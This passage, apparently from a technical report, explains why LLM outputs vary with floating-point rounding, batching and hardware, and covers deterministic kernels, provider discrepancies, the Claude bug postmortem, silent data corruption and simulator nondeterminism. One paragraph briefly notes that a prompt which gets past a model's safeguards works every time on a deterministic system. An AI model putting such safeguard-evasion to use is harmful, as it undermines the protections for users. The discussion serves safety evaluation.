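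In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured larger slowdowns. On their H100, the Thinking Machines kernel for matrix multiplication was up to 63% slower than NVIDIA's library, partly because it does not use some newer hardware features. SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode.

Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only on one type of GPU, and they don't help when the number of GPUs sharing a matrix multiplication changes. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of changing that number on Qwen3 models and built kernels that keep the order of additions fixed even when it changes.

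### Checking fast output against a fixed-order replay

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one request has to be repeatable. In a test by Gond and colleagues, eleven simultaneous requests produced 931 tokens per second in SGLang's normal mode. When one of them needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the batch-invariant kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Their system, LLM-42, reached 911 with the same requests.

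LLM-42 generates all tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks the requests that need repeatable output by running the same model again on a fixed number of recent tokens at once. In most kernels, the order of addition depends on how many tokens are processed at once and is the same for every position. Keeping that number fixed therefore gives a token the same result whatever else the server is doing. When too few tokens remain at the end of an answer, the software adds dummy tokens to reach the fixed number.

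Suppose LLM-42 checks four tokens at a time. It starts from a token it has already confirmed and generates three candidates to follow it. The replay takes these four tokens and computes the next token after each one. If the first three results match the candidates, the server keeps the candidates and adds the replay's fourth token. If the first mismatch is at the second candidate, the server keeps the first candidate, replaces the second with the replay's token, and discards the third. In both cases, it overwrites the stored intermediate values with those from the replay, because later tokens depend on them.

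The replay is efficient because a GPU can process known tokens in parallel, while it has to generate new ones one at a time. Longer windows make the check more efficient per token, but the server has to discard more tokens whenever the replay produces a different token. It had to generate 6.8% extra tokens with 32-token windows and 46.4% extra with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together. Even when all requests had to be repeatable, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

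These speed tests used only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and in the current prototype each check briefly pauses all other requests. LLM-42 also doesn't produce the same text on different types of GPU, since each type may use its own kernel for a job of the same size.

### One order of addition on every GPU

In September 2026, Cooper and colleagues presented ReproFuse, which is meant to give the same results on different types of GPU. Like LayerCast, it stores the parameters of the linear layers in BF16 and calculates in FP32. But it converts the parameters inside the processor, immediately before use, so it only has to read the BF16 version from memory. It uses only the ordinary fused multiply-add, not the matrix units.

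The order of addition in ReproFuse depends only on the dimensions of the matrices. ReproFuse uses fixed kernel settings, whereas tuning software normally tries several on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran this search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and it chose the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix sizes. For one size, repeating the search on the same GPU gave a different result because two settings were almost equally fast.

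ReproFuse also fixes how a kernel splits a long sum. A common rule bases the number of pieces on the GPU's core count, and for one matrix this gave 2 pieces on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100. ReproFuse bases the number on the length of the sum instead, and adds the partial sums in a fixed order. When Cooper and colleagues used atomic additions, which add the partial sums in any order, 50 runs gave 50 different results in 15 of 18 cases. Fixing the order didn't make the kernel slower.

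The three GPUs returned identical bits in all seven test multiplications. The results also stay the same for any batch size up to 64 requests. Above that, ReproFuse switches to other settings.

ReproFuse completed whole evaluations 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. But because it doesn't use the matrix units, its multiplications typically took 2.4 times as long as TF32 multiplications on those units when generating text, and 5.6 times as long when processing prompts. It is therefore better suited to evaluators who have to compare results across GPU types than to companies that serve many users.

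Cooper and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using greedy decoding on one GPU at a time. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least two of the three GPU types produced different text.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary BF16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 88.86 | 0.15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH500 | 93.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
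| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 100 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 70.81 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 99.49 | 0.51 | 0 |

In the other seven combinations, the figure was between 31% and 100% for ordinary BF16 and zero for both LayerCast and ReproFuse. The differences between those two systems come from very few questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198 science questions, so 0.51% is one question.

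### When a rounding difference changes a token

To explain these figures, Cooper and colleagues compare the decision margin g with the shift, which is the difference between the margins that two GPUs compute at the same position. The GPUs choose different tokens only if the shift is larger than the margin and favours the second-best token. Margins are differences between natural logarithms of probabilities, so a margin of 0.1 means the best token is about 10% more likely than the next.

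If margins and shifts are independent, the probability that a token flips is

p = ½ E[P(g < |shift|)]

Here P(g < |shift|) is the share of positions with a margin smaller than a given shift, and E is the average over all shifts. The factor ½ is there because only half of the shifts make the margin smaller. As before, an answer of L tokens then differs with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

Most margins are much larger than any rounding difference. The median was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. But about 1% were below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 was below 0.001. For small x, the share of margins below x is roughly x times a constant between 0.06 and 0.17.

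As a rough calculation, take P(g < x) = 0.1x and use the median shift in place of all the different shifts. In BF16 the median shift was 0.063, which gives

p = ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.00315

1 − (1 − 0.00315)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

About 96% of 1,000-token answers should therefore differ. The next table shows the same calculation for the other median shifts that Cooper and colleagues report.

| Method and GPUs | Median shift | Flips per million tokens | Differing answers, 1,000 tokens | Differing answers, 10,000 tokens |
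|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 | 0.063 | 3,150 | 96% | almost 100% |
| LayerCast, A100 and L40S | 0.000018 | 0.9 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| LayerCast, comparison with H100 | 0.000036 | 1.8 | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| ReproFuse, comparison with H100 | 0.0000079 | 0.4 | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The estimates are about the same size as the measured figures, which were 31% to 100% for BF16 and at most 0.51% for LayerCast. They can't match exactly, because the answers had different lengths and the measurements covered three pairs of GPUs. The estimates also use the median shift in place of the average. If the share of small margins is proportional to x, then p depends on the average shift, which a few large shifts can raise well above the median.

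The calculation also shows that a small benchmark can easily miss a low rate of differing answers. LayerCast had no differing answers on the 30 problems of AIME'24, but even if 1% of answers differed in general, a test of 30 problems would find no differences about three times out of four.

The margins at the first differing token support this explanation. In BF16 their median was 0.125, the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32. Under LayerCast the median was between 0.00001 and 0.00007, close to the much smaller shifts of FP32.

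### Higher precision and fixed order

The number of flips is proportional to the size of the shifts, so higher precision makes flips rarer but never eliminates them. If the same proportion held for FP64, whose rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller than those of FP32, flips would be too rare to appear in any benchmark. But FP64 parameters take four times as much memory as BF16 parameters, and the GPUs would still compute slightly different numbers.

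With a fixed order of addition and arithmetic that follows the standard, the shift is exactly zero. Ties are harmless too, because both GPUs compute the same tie and resolve it by the same rule. Under LayerCast, the A100 and the L40S computed bit-identical margins at only 4% of positions. Under ReproFuse, they did so at 98.4% of positions overall, and at all positions for two of the three models.

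ReproFuse fixes the order only in the linear layers. Attention, normalisation and the final choice of token still use the inference program's kernels, which can differ between GPUs. This explains the one token that still flipped, in Qwen3-4B's answer to a GSM8K question. On the A100 and the L40S, the best token was ahead by 0.0000038. On the H100, the two best tokens were exactly tied, and the software took the one with the lower number in the vocabulary.

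Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the attention kernel in the model's first layer. The kernel's output on the H100 differed by about 0.00000006 from its output on the other two GPUs, and this discrepancy grew through the later layers. The resulting flip was the only one among 381,426 tokens on that benchmark and did not change the final answer. To guarantee that no such flips occur, attention and the other remaining operations would also need kernels with a fixed order.

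### The case against a single deterministic answer

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making identical answers a goal, because a language model defines a probability for every possible answer and showing one fixed answer per prompt hides this range of behaviour. They claim that single-answer tests can make a model look perfectly reliable even though it often fails when the prompt is reworded. Tests with greedy decoding can also miss abilities that appear when the model gets several attempts.

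Some methods improve a model's reasoning by sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer, which Joshi and colleagues argue is pointless if all the solutions are the same. They also argue that a test that looks at one answer per prompt underestimates the risk of dangerous text, because a model may produce it only rarely. They add that once someone has found a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, it works every time on a deterministic system.

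Most of this is an argument against greedy decoding and single runs, and it applies even if the arithmetic doesn't vary. Random sampling can be repeatable too. Gond and colleagues describe how SGLang adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly the probability the model gives it. A seed determines the random numbers, so the same prompt and seed always produce the same token if the scores are identical.

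With repeatable arithmetic, an evaluator can draw 1,000 answers with 1,000 seeds and later reproduce any of them. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 samples on average, the evaluator has a 63% chance of finding at least one in 1,000 samples and a 95% chance in 3,000. The evaluator can then rerun the seed that produced the dangerous answer to study it. Without repeatable arithmetic, the same seed might produce a harmless answer the next time.

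Rounding differences are a poor substitute for sampling, because they will almost never lead the model to output a token with a probability of 30% when another has 60%. How often they change a token also depends on the server's load. In the Feynman test, the split of 992 to 8 reflects how the requests happened to be batched, and is not a good measure of the probability the model assigns to each phrase.

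Joshi and colleagues distinguish intended sampling from numerical nondeterminism, and they accept that bitwise identical output is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits. They want the normal goal to be stable frequencies of different answers across seeds, hardware and batch sizes, which is compatible with repeatable sampling. Their objection applies more strongly to imposing the overhead of determinism on every user, and Gond and colleagues cite it as a reason to make determinism optional for each request.

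A repeatable score can be unrepresentative, because a fixed order of addition is only one of many and another may give a slightly different score. On Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the scores from ReproFuse and LayerCast differed by one or two problems per benchmark, although their calculations were about equally accurate.

Reporting only the best of several seeds can greatly inflate a score. Suppose that a model averages 45% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 9 points across seeds. An evaluator who tries 20 seeds and publishes only the best result will typically report a little over 60%. With repeatable arithmetic, anyone who uses that seed will get the same score, even though it is far above the model's average. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing the seeds before the test and publishing the result for each one.

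## Telling a software bug or a faulty chip from ordinary rounding

A wrong setting, a compiler bug or a defective chip can change a model's answers too, and in a benchmark score the effect may look just like rounding. One difference is that rounding errors have a maximum size. If a program adds n products in a format with unit roundoff u, the error of the total is at most about

n × u × (sum of the products' magnitudes)

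For 4,096 products added in FP32, the worst-case rounding error is 0.024% of the sum of their magnitudes, but the error is usually much smaller because individual errors partly cancel. Storing the total in BF16 can add another 0.4% of the total itself.

A discrepancy between two computed sums should be judged relative to the total magnitude of the terms added, not relative to the result. In Thinking Machines' two matrix products, the magnitudes in each sum add up to roughly a billion, so the difference of 1,669 between the products is only one or two parts in a million, even though it can look like a fault.

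Rounding errors tend to scatter on both sides of the exact value. An error is suspicious if it is far above the bound for rounding error, nearly always has the same sign, or appears only on certain machines or for certain inputs. But some of these patterns can have innocent causes. NVIDIA's tensor cores cut digits off, which pushes most results slightly towards zero, and ordinary rounding can change with the batch size.

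### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse between August and early September 2025. The company runs these models on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Two of the bugs were unrelated to rounding. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed requests. The other was a configuration error on the TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

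The remaining bug was in the code that selects tokens. Claude uses top-p sampling, in which the software collects tokens from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and then draws one of them at random. Each model runs on tens of chips or more, so the chips must exchange data to sort the tokens by probability.

The model computed these probabilities in BF16. But the part of the TPU that handles such lists works natively in FP32, and Google's compiler, XLA, can make a program faster by moving some operations to FP32. The setting `xla_allow_excess_precision`, which is on by default, permits this. As a result, operations that should have picked the same token as most likely ran in different formats and sometimes picked different ones, so the most likely token could be missing from the selection.

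Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.501. BF16 numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.004 apart, so the probability is rounded to 0.5 when stored in BF16. One operation computes the maximum probability in FP32 and gets 0.501. Another keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that maximum, so it discards this token because 0.5 is less than 0.501. If both operations used the same format, either BF16 or FP32, the token would be kept. Both numbers are correct to within the rounding of their format, but the program has a bug because it relies on them being equal.

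Anthropic had noticed in December 2024 that its TPU software occasionally dropped the likeliest token at temperature zero, which means greedy decoding, and had added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the selection code to fix the precision problem, and removed the workaround. (The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August as the date.)

The workaround had also been hiding a different bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most likely tokens and should make mistakes only among the least likely of them. XLA translated the operation wrongly on TPUs, so it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. The failures looked random because they depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

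Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, although engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The company rolled back the change, then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough, and moved some more operations to FP32.

### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

According to Anthropic, its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also admits relying too much on noisy evaluations. The three bugs overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could look at.

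Noise alone could have hidden the routing error in its early weeks. A bug that affects 0.8% of requests lowers a score by at most 0.8 points, even if it makes every affected answer wrong. For a model that gets half of the questions right, an evaluator would need about 31,000 independent answers from each version for a 0.8-point difference to reach two standard deviations.

A test that targets the defect directly needs far fewer answers. At temperature zero, the software should always emit the highest-scoring token, so a single exception proves that the selection code is wrong. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters, built evaluations that better separate working from broken implementations, and promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. The postmortem doesn't give the size of the drop in any benchmark score, so outsiders can't judge how sensitive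 the old evaluations would have had to be to detect it.

Complaints about quality can arise without a fault in the arithmetic or the servers. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a later wave of complaints to three changes in its products, and reported that the API and the software that runs the models were unaffected.

### One open-weight model, many providers

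When a developer publishes a model's parameters, any company can offer the model through its own API. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The company ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the 30 AIME 2025 problems 32 times at each provider. The table gives the median scores in per cent.

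| Provider | First results | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | not listed |

At this level, the sampling standard deviation is about 4.6 points for a single run and about 1 point for a median of 32 runs. Chance could therefore explain a difference of one problem, or 3.3 points, but not Azure's 13-point gap. A Microsoft engineer confirmed that the gap arose because an old version of vLLM ignored the reasoning effort setting, so the model ran at medium effort instead of the requested high. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score.

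*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports differences between providers for every open model it tested on GPQA-Diamond, using four runs each. Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. Many of the errors it lists are failed requests, in which providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty or truncated answers, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Changing how a model was split across GPUs had a measurable but small effect. A large gap between two providers is therefore much more likely to come from settings and software than from rounding.

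Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, came to a similar view after users complained about low scores. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these cases to wrong decoding settings. Failures to call external tools correctly had another cause, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users to use versions of the model with a corrected chat template.

### Tests for a provider's set-up

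Moonshot AI has published a set of tests that providers and their customers can run. The first test checks that the API enforces the right sampling settings. A short image benchmark then catches gross errors in a few minutes, and another checks how the provider prepares images. AIME 2025 tests long answers, which reveal damage that doesn't show up in short ones, caused by compressed parameters or errors in the stored intermediate values. The official API scores 98.4% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 runs. Sampling noise in that average is about 0.4 points, so a provider that scores 95% is almost certainly running something different from the official API. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

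The set also includes a test of tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of prompts to the provider and compares the model's stop reasons and tool calls with those from Moonshot's API. This measures agreement with a service that Moonshot sells, so an error in that service would count against providers that got it right. Willison mentions that OpenAI also includes a compatibility test with gpt-oss.

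An evaluator who can run the model locally doesn't have to rely on the developer's API. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two large samples of answers, one from the provider and one from the published parameters. If both come from the same model, an answer from the provider resembles a local answer as closely as two local answers resemble each other. The study tested 31 endpoints from nine providers against a full-precision reference and an FP16 reference, so an endpoint that only differed by using FP16 could still match one of them. Some endpoints differed more from the reference than a different language model would have. The test assumes that the provider isn't trying to pass it, so audits of an untrusted provider need stronger evidence.

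### Chips that return wrong results without an error

Even when the software is correct, faulty hardware can return a wrong result without raising an alarm, which is called silent data corruption. Two 2021 reports, *Silent data corruptions at scale* from Meta and *Cores that don't count* from Google, drew attention to the problem in large fleets of machines. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) cite both in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* for the observation that defects in individual devices cause errors only at certain temperatures or levels of load. By 2023, Google expected silent data corruption to affect the training of its largest model every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023).

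The size of the error depends on which bits change. If a fault flips the highest exponent bit of 0.5 in BF16, the number becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸. If it flips the lowest exponent bit, the result is 1, and if it flips the last bit of the significand, the result is about 0.504, which is indistinguishable from a rounding error. Real faults often do more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's logic circuits and found several kinds of wrong output, including infinities, zeros and "not a number" values. Most of the bit flips it found involved more than one bit.

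In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced one incident to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times on the faulty GPU. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Rounding can't turn a value of that size into infinity. When the team rescaled the inputs, the errors appeared only in certain ranges of values, so a standard test using values outside those ranges would have missed the fault.

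A monitoring system found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, or one incident in about 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, an evaluation that uses eight GPUs for a day has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of encountering an incident. The true rate may be higher, because the system counts only what it detects, but an evaluator who gets an odd score should still look for a software bug first.

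Training runs are much larger than evaluation runs, and their errors stay in the model. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests and trained the same models on them and on healthy servers, using a compiler that fixes the order of all operations. The healthy servers produced identical results, so any difference on a failed server came from a fault rather than rounding. On the worst server, nearly 3% of the values in one part of the network were wrong. Yet during training from scratch, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was nearly identical on all servers, even as the models' parameters grew increasingly different.

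They also fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks. On one faulty server, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the model scored 0% on a test where the healthy server's model scored 90.79%. Most of the other faulty servers produced models about as good as the healthy server's, and changing the random seed altered at least as many answers as the faults did.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, compared the effects of simulated hardware faults with the normal variation between training runs. They repeated fault-free runs, recorded the largest difference between any two, and then deliberately flipped bits in further runs. Faults in the queries and keys, which determine how much the model attends to each earlier token, changed the loss only modestly at first but led to the largest difference at the end. The experiments used two models with fewer than 150 million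 parameters, so the pattern may not hold at full scale. Still, a normal-looking loss curve is weak evidence that the hardware worked.

### Finding faulty hardware

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year. Zheng, Wang and colleagues report that synthetic stress tests miss over 60% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues report a detection rate of about 70% for such tests. The two teams presumably used different tests or different samples of GPUs, but by either figure, a chip that passes a stress test may still be defective.

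Checksums can test a matrix multiplication while it runs. To check C = AB, the program adds up each row of C. It also adds up each row of B and multiplies A by the resulting column. In exact arithmetic, the two columns are equal:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), AB = (19 22; 43 50)

Row sums of AB: 41 and 93

A × row sums of B: (1 × 11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93)

If a fault changes the 22 to 26, the first row sum becomes 45 and no longer matches. With floating-point numbers, the two columns nearly always differ slightly, so the program needs a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches smaller faults but raises more false alarms. Ma and colleagues could not detect faults reliably this way.

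Lei and colleagues reduce rounding error by using the higher precision at which GPUs add up products internally. When a checksum still looks suspicious, their system repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the two results bit by bit. This slowed training by 0.86%. Networks that calculate with integers avoid the problem because integer sums are exact. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a check for these networks that needs no threshold and identifies the row, column and size of the error.

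### A diagnostic order

An evaluator with access to the machines can narrow down the cause of a strange result by making four comparisons, starting with the easiest. All four require the same parameters, software versions, batch size and input tokens.

| Comparison | Outcome | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat on the same machine | Bits vary | Atomic additions or a timing bug; if the software rules these out, an intermittent chip fault |
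| | Bits agree | Ordinary rounding, a repeatable bug, or a fault that is either constant or very rare |
| Run on other machines with the same chip model | All agree | Rounding or software, not a single bad chip |
| | One machine differs | A faulty chip or a different setting on that machine |
| Compare with an FP32 or FP64 reference | Small errors that shrink in a more precise format | Ordinary rounding |
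| | Errors far above the bound, or equally large in every format | A bug, or a faulty chip if only one machine has them |
| Find the first operation that differs and run it alone on saved inputs | Wrong on one chip | That chip is faulty |
| | Wrong on every chip of one type | A kernel or compiler bug |
| | Correct to within rounding | A later step, such as a comparison, magnifies the difference |

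A few repeats can't rule out an intermittent fault. Lei and colleagues ran a small training job 50 times on a faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, it takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in the first two runs but not in the next two, then jumped again in several later runs at completely different steps. A repeatable software bug would have caused the jump at the same step each time.

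When two machines disagree, the evaluator needs a third to tell which one is wrong. For large clusters, Lei and colleagues describe a faster method from an earlier ByteDance system, in which engineers divide the machines into groups in two ways, like the rows and columns of a grid, and repeat the job on each group. The faulty machine is the one in both the failing row and the failing column.

When a system is compared with a reference, both should process the same fixed text, because texts they generate themselves may diverge early. The reference should also use separately written code where possible, because running the same program in FP64 removes nearly all the rounding but keeps bugs such as a wrong template or a missing step.

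Engineers find the first operation that differs by saving intermediate values and comparing them in order, starting from the input. Zheng and colleagues first compare short fingerprints at a few points in the network, then examine every intermediate value only in the group of machines where the fingerprints differ. Machines of the same type should produce identical bits, but results from different types may differ from the first layer on, so the evaluator has to look for the first difference larger than the rounding bound.

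Saving all these values can make the problem disappear. Anthropic's approximate top-k failures changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. One of the faulty servers that Ma and colleagues tested made errors far less often when they compared its results after every part of the network, probably because the extra communication reduced the load on the chips. It is safer to record a suspicious operation's inputs during a normal run and investigate that operation separately afterwards.

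## Testing AI systems in simulators that do not repeat exactly

Engineers test driving systems and robots in simulators before trying them near people. At each time step, often a few hundredths of a second, the AI system receives simulated sensor data and returns commands such as steering and braking.

Rounding can change the outcome of such a test in two ways. A tiny difference can grow from step to step until two runs no longer resemble each other. It can also change the result of a single comparison, such as whether a number is below zero, and make the program take a different branch.

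### Errors that double at every step

The logistic map is a textbook example of error growth. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and applies the same rule again and again:

x → 4x(1 − x)

The table follows two starting values that differ by 0.001.

| Step | First run | Second run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9956 | 0.0012 |
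| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |

The difference sometimes shrinks, but on average it doubles at each step. This follows from writing x as sin²(a) for some angle a. The rule then gives 4 sin²(a) cos²(a), which equals sin²(2a), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it, and after n steps that error is 2ⁿ times as large.

If a rounding error doubles at each step, an FP32 error that starts at about 2⁻²⁴ grows to fill the whole range after roughly 24 steps. In FP64 this takes about 53 steps. Each extra binary digit delays it by one step, so even a format with 100 decimal digits would delay it for only about 332 steps.

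Errors in a driving simulator usually grow more slowly, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose they double every second and a car is 100 metres from the origin of the map. Neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 0.008 mm apart there, so a difference in the last digit reaches 1 cm after about 10 seconds. In FP64 it takes about 39 seconds, so FP64 may be precise enough for a short test, but not for a half-hour drive.

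### What survives when single runs do not

Long-run frequencies are often much less sensitive. In the logistic map, the angle is equally likely to point in any direction, so x is below 0.25 in a third of all steps. Two runs that have drifted apart fall below 0.25 at different steps, but about equally often. Climate models rely on the same property to estimate how often it will rain 30 years from now, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day that far ahead.

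Limited precision can also spoil the frequencies. An equivalent way to calculate the logistic map is to store the angle as a fraction of 180°, double it at each step and drop the whole-number part. In binary, doubling shifts the digits one place to the left. An FP64 number between 0.5 and 1 has at most 53 digits after the point, so after at most 53 steps none are left and the result stays at 0. The frequencies are then completely wrong, even though no step involves rounding.

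The original formula runs longer before its values become 0. In FP32, about one step in 9,000 lands so close to 0.5 that the next value rounds to exactly 1, and every value after that is 0. It is therefore safer to compute statistics from many short runs than from one very long run.

### Ghosts in a model of land use

The second problem can occur even when errors do not grow. Agent-based models simulate many individuals who follow simple rules, which often involve comparing numbers. Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts (2003), in *The Ghost in the Model (and other effects of floating point arithmetic)*, describe one such model, FEARLUS, in which land managers decide each year how to use their land. In one version, a parcel has two possible uses, one that gains its manager 0.4 units of wealth and one that loses 0.6. A manager whose wealth falls below zero has to sell land, at 10,000 units per parcel.

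One manager started with a balance of zero, then chose the profitable use 15 times and the loss-making use 10 times. The exact balance is 15 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.6 = 0, so the manager should have kept the parcel. But neither 0.4 nor 0.6 has an exact binary form, and the computed balance was −0.000000000000000222. Because this was negative, the program sold the parcel and added 10,000 to the balance. The debt was too small to affect the sum, which came to exactly 10,000.

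The programmer had assumed that someone who had just sold land because of debt could never afford to buy any. This manager could, and bought a neighbour's parcel after the program had removed the manager from its yearly schedule. The manager became a "ghost" that owned land but never made a decision, gained or lost anything, or went bankrupt.

Polhill and colleagues checked all 112,227 sequences of 25 choices in which the exact balance first returns to zero at the end, and found that the computed balance was negative in 87% of them. The result also depends on the computer. The journal version, *The Ghost in the Model (and Other Effects of Floating Point Arithmetic)* (2005), reports that 97,536 sequences could produce a ghost on a Sun computer but only 27,144 on a Pentium 4, which calculated with more digits before storing the result.

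Ghosts also changed the overall result. Every manager in the model chose at random, so both uses should have stayed about equally common, but the profitable use became steadily rarer as ghosts accumulated, because ghosts kept the loss-making use that had bankrupted the previous owners. This happened with any random seed, so averaging over more runs would not have removed the bias. None of the team's published results had used these settings.

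### When a wrong branch matters

Izquierdo and Polhill (2006), in *Is Your Model Susceptible to Floating-Point Errors?*, call such comparisons knife-edge thresholds. The term applies only if the two branches lead to clearly different results. Checking whether a number is negative in order to take its absolute value, for example, is harmless, because a number close to zero stays close to zero on either branch.

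They tested several models, including Robert Axelrod's model of how social norms survive or collapse. Dividing all its payoffs by 10 should make no difference, but it turns whole numbers into fractions such as 0.3, which the computer has to round. The results differed in 999 of 1,000 pairs of runs. When they multiplied the payoffs by 10 instead, all 1,000 pairs agreed. Yet the norm collapsed in about the same share of runs with rounded and unrounded payoffs, because the wrong branches acted like a slight increase in the model's existing random mutation. In FEARLUS, by contrast, the errors favoured one side of the threshold, so they added up.

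If the possible values are well separated, the programmer can make comparisons with the threshold reliable by adding a tolerance. Wealth in the FEARLUS example is always a multiple of 0.2, so the program can treat two values as equal if they differ by less than a third of 0.2. Izquierdo and Polhill prove that this always selects the right branch as long as each value's error is less than half the tolerance. Using gains of 4 and losses of 6 would also work, since computers store whole numbers of this size exactly. Izquierdo and Polhill's other remedies are calculating with fractions, rounding values to a few digits, and using interval arithmetic, which flags any uncertain comparison.

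A tolerance of this kind doesn't help in a driving test. The clearance between a car and a pedestrian can take any value, so the possible values have no gap where the threshold could go. When a run ends with a clearance close to zero, the engineer has to find out how much the clearance varies from run to run.

### Rounding and timing in a driving simulator

Many driving simulators use game engines, which have to keep games running smoothly on any computer. Some engines set the length of each simulated step to the time the previous frame took, so a busy computer takes longer steps. Suppose a car brakes from 10 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared, and the engine updates its speed before moving it. The car stops after 6 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds, and after 6.125 metres with steps of 0.025 seconds. The exact distance is 6.25 metres. The 0.125-metre difference between the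 two runs is thousands of times larger than an FP32 rounding error in the car's position.

Fixing the step length removes this problem, but the order of events can still change. The engine runs physics, graphics and navigation as separate threads, and the operating system controls when each one runs. If a command arrives one step late, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has moved another half a metre.

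Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how closely repeated runs of the same test matched in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator based on the Unreal game engine. They fixed the time step at 0.05 seconds and ran each of six tests 1,000 times. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes at a T-junction, with no AI driver. They also ran other programs on the same computer to keep its processor and GPU up to 95% busy.

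At every moment in a test, the position of each car and pedestrian has a standard deviation across the runs. The table gives the largest of these values for each test. The last column leaves out everything after a collision and all runs with more than 75% load.

| Test | All results | Up to 75% load, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
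| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, with a collision | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |

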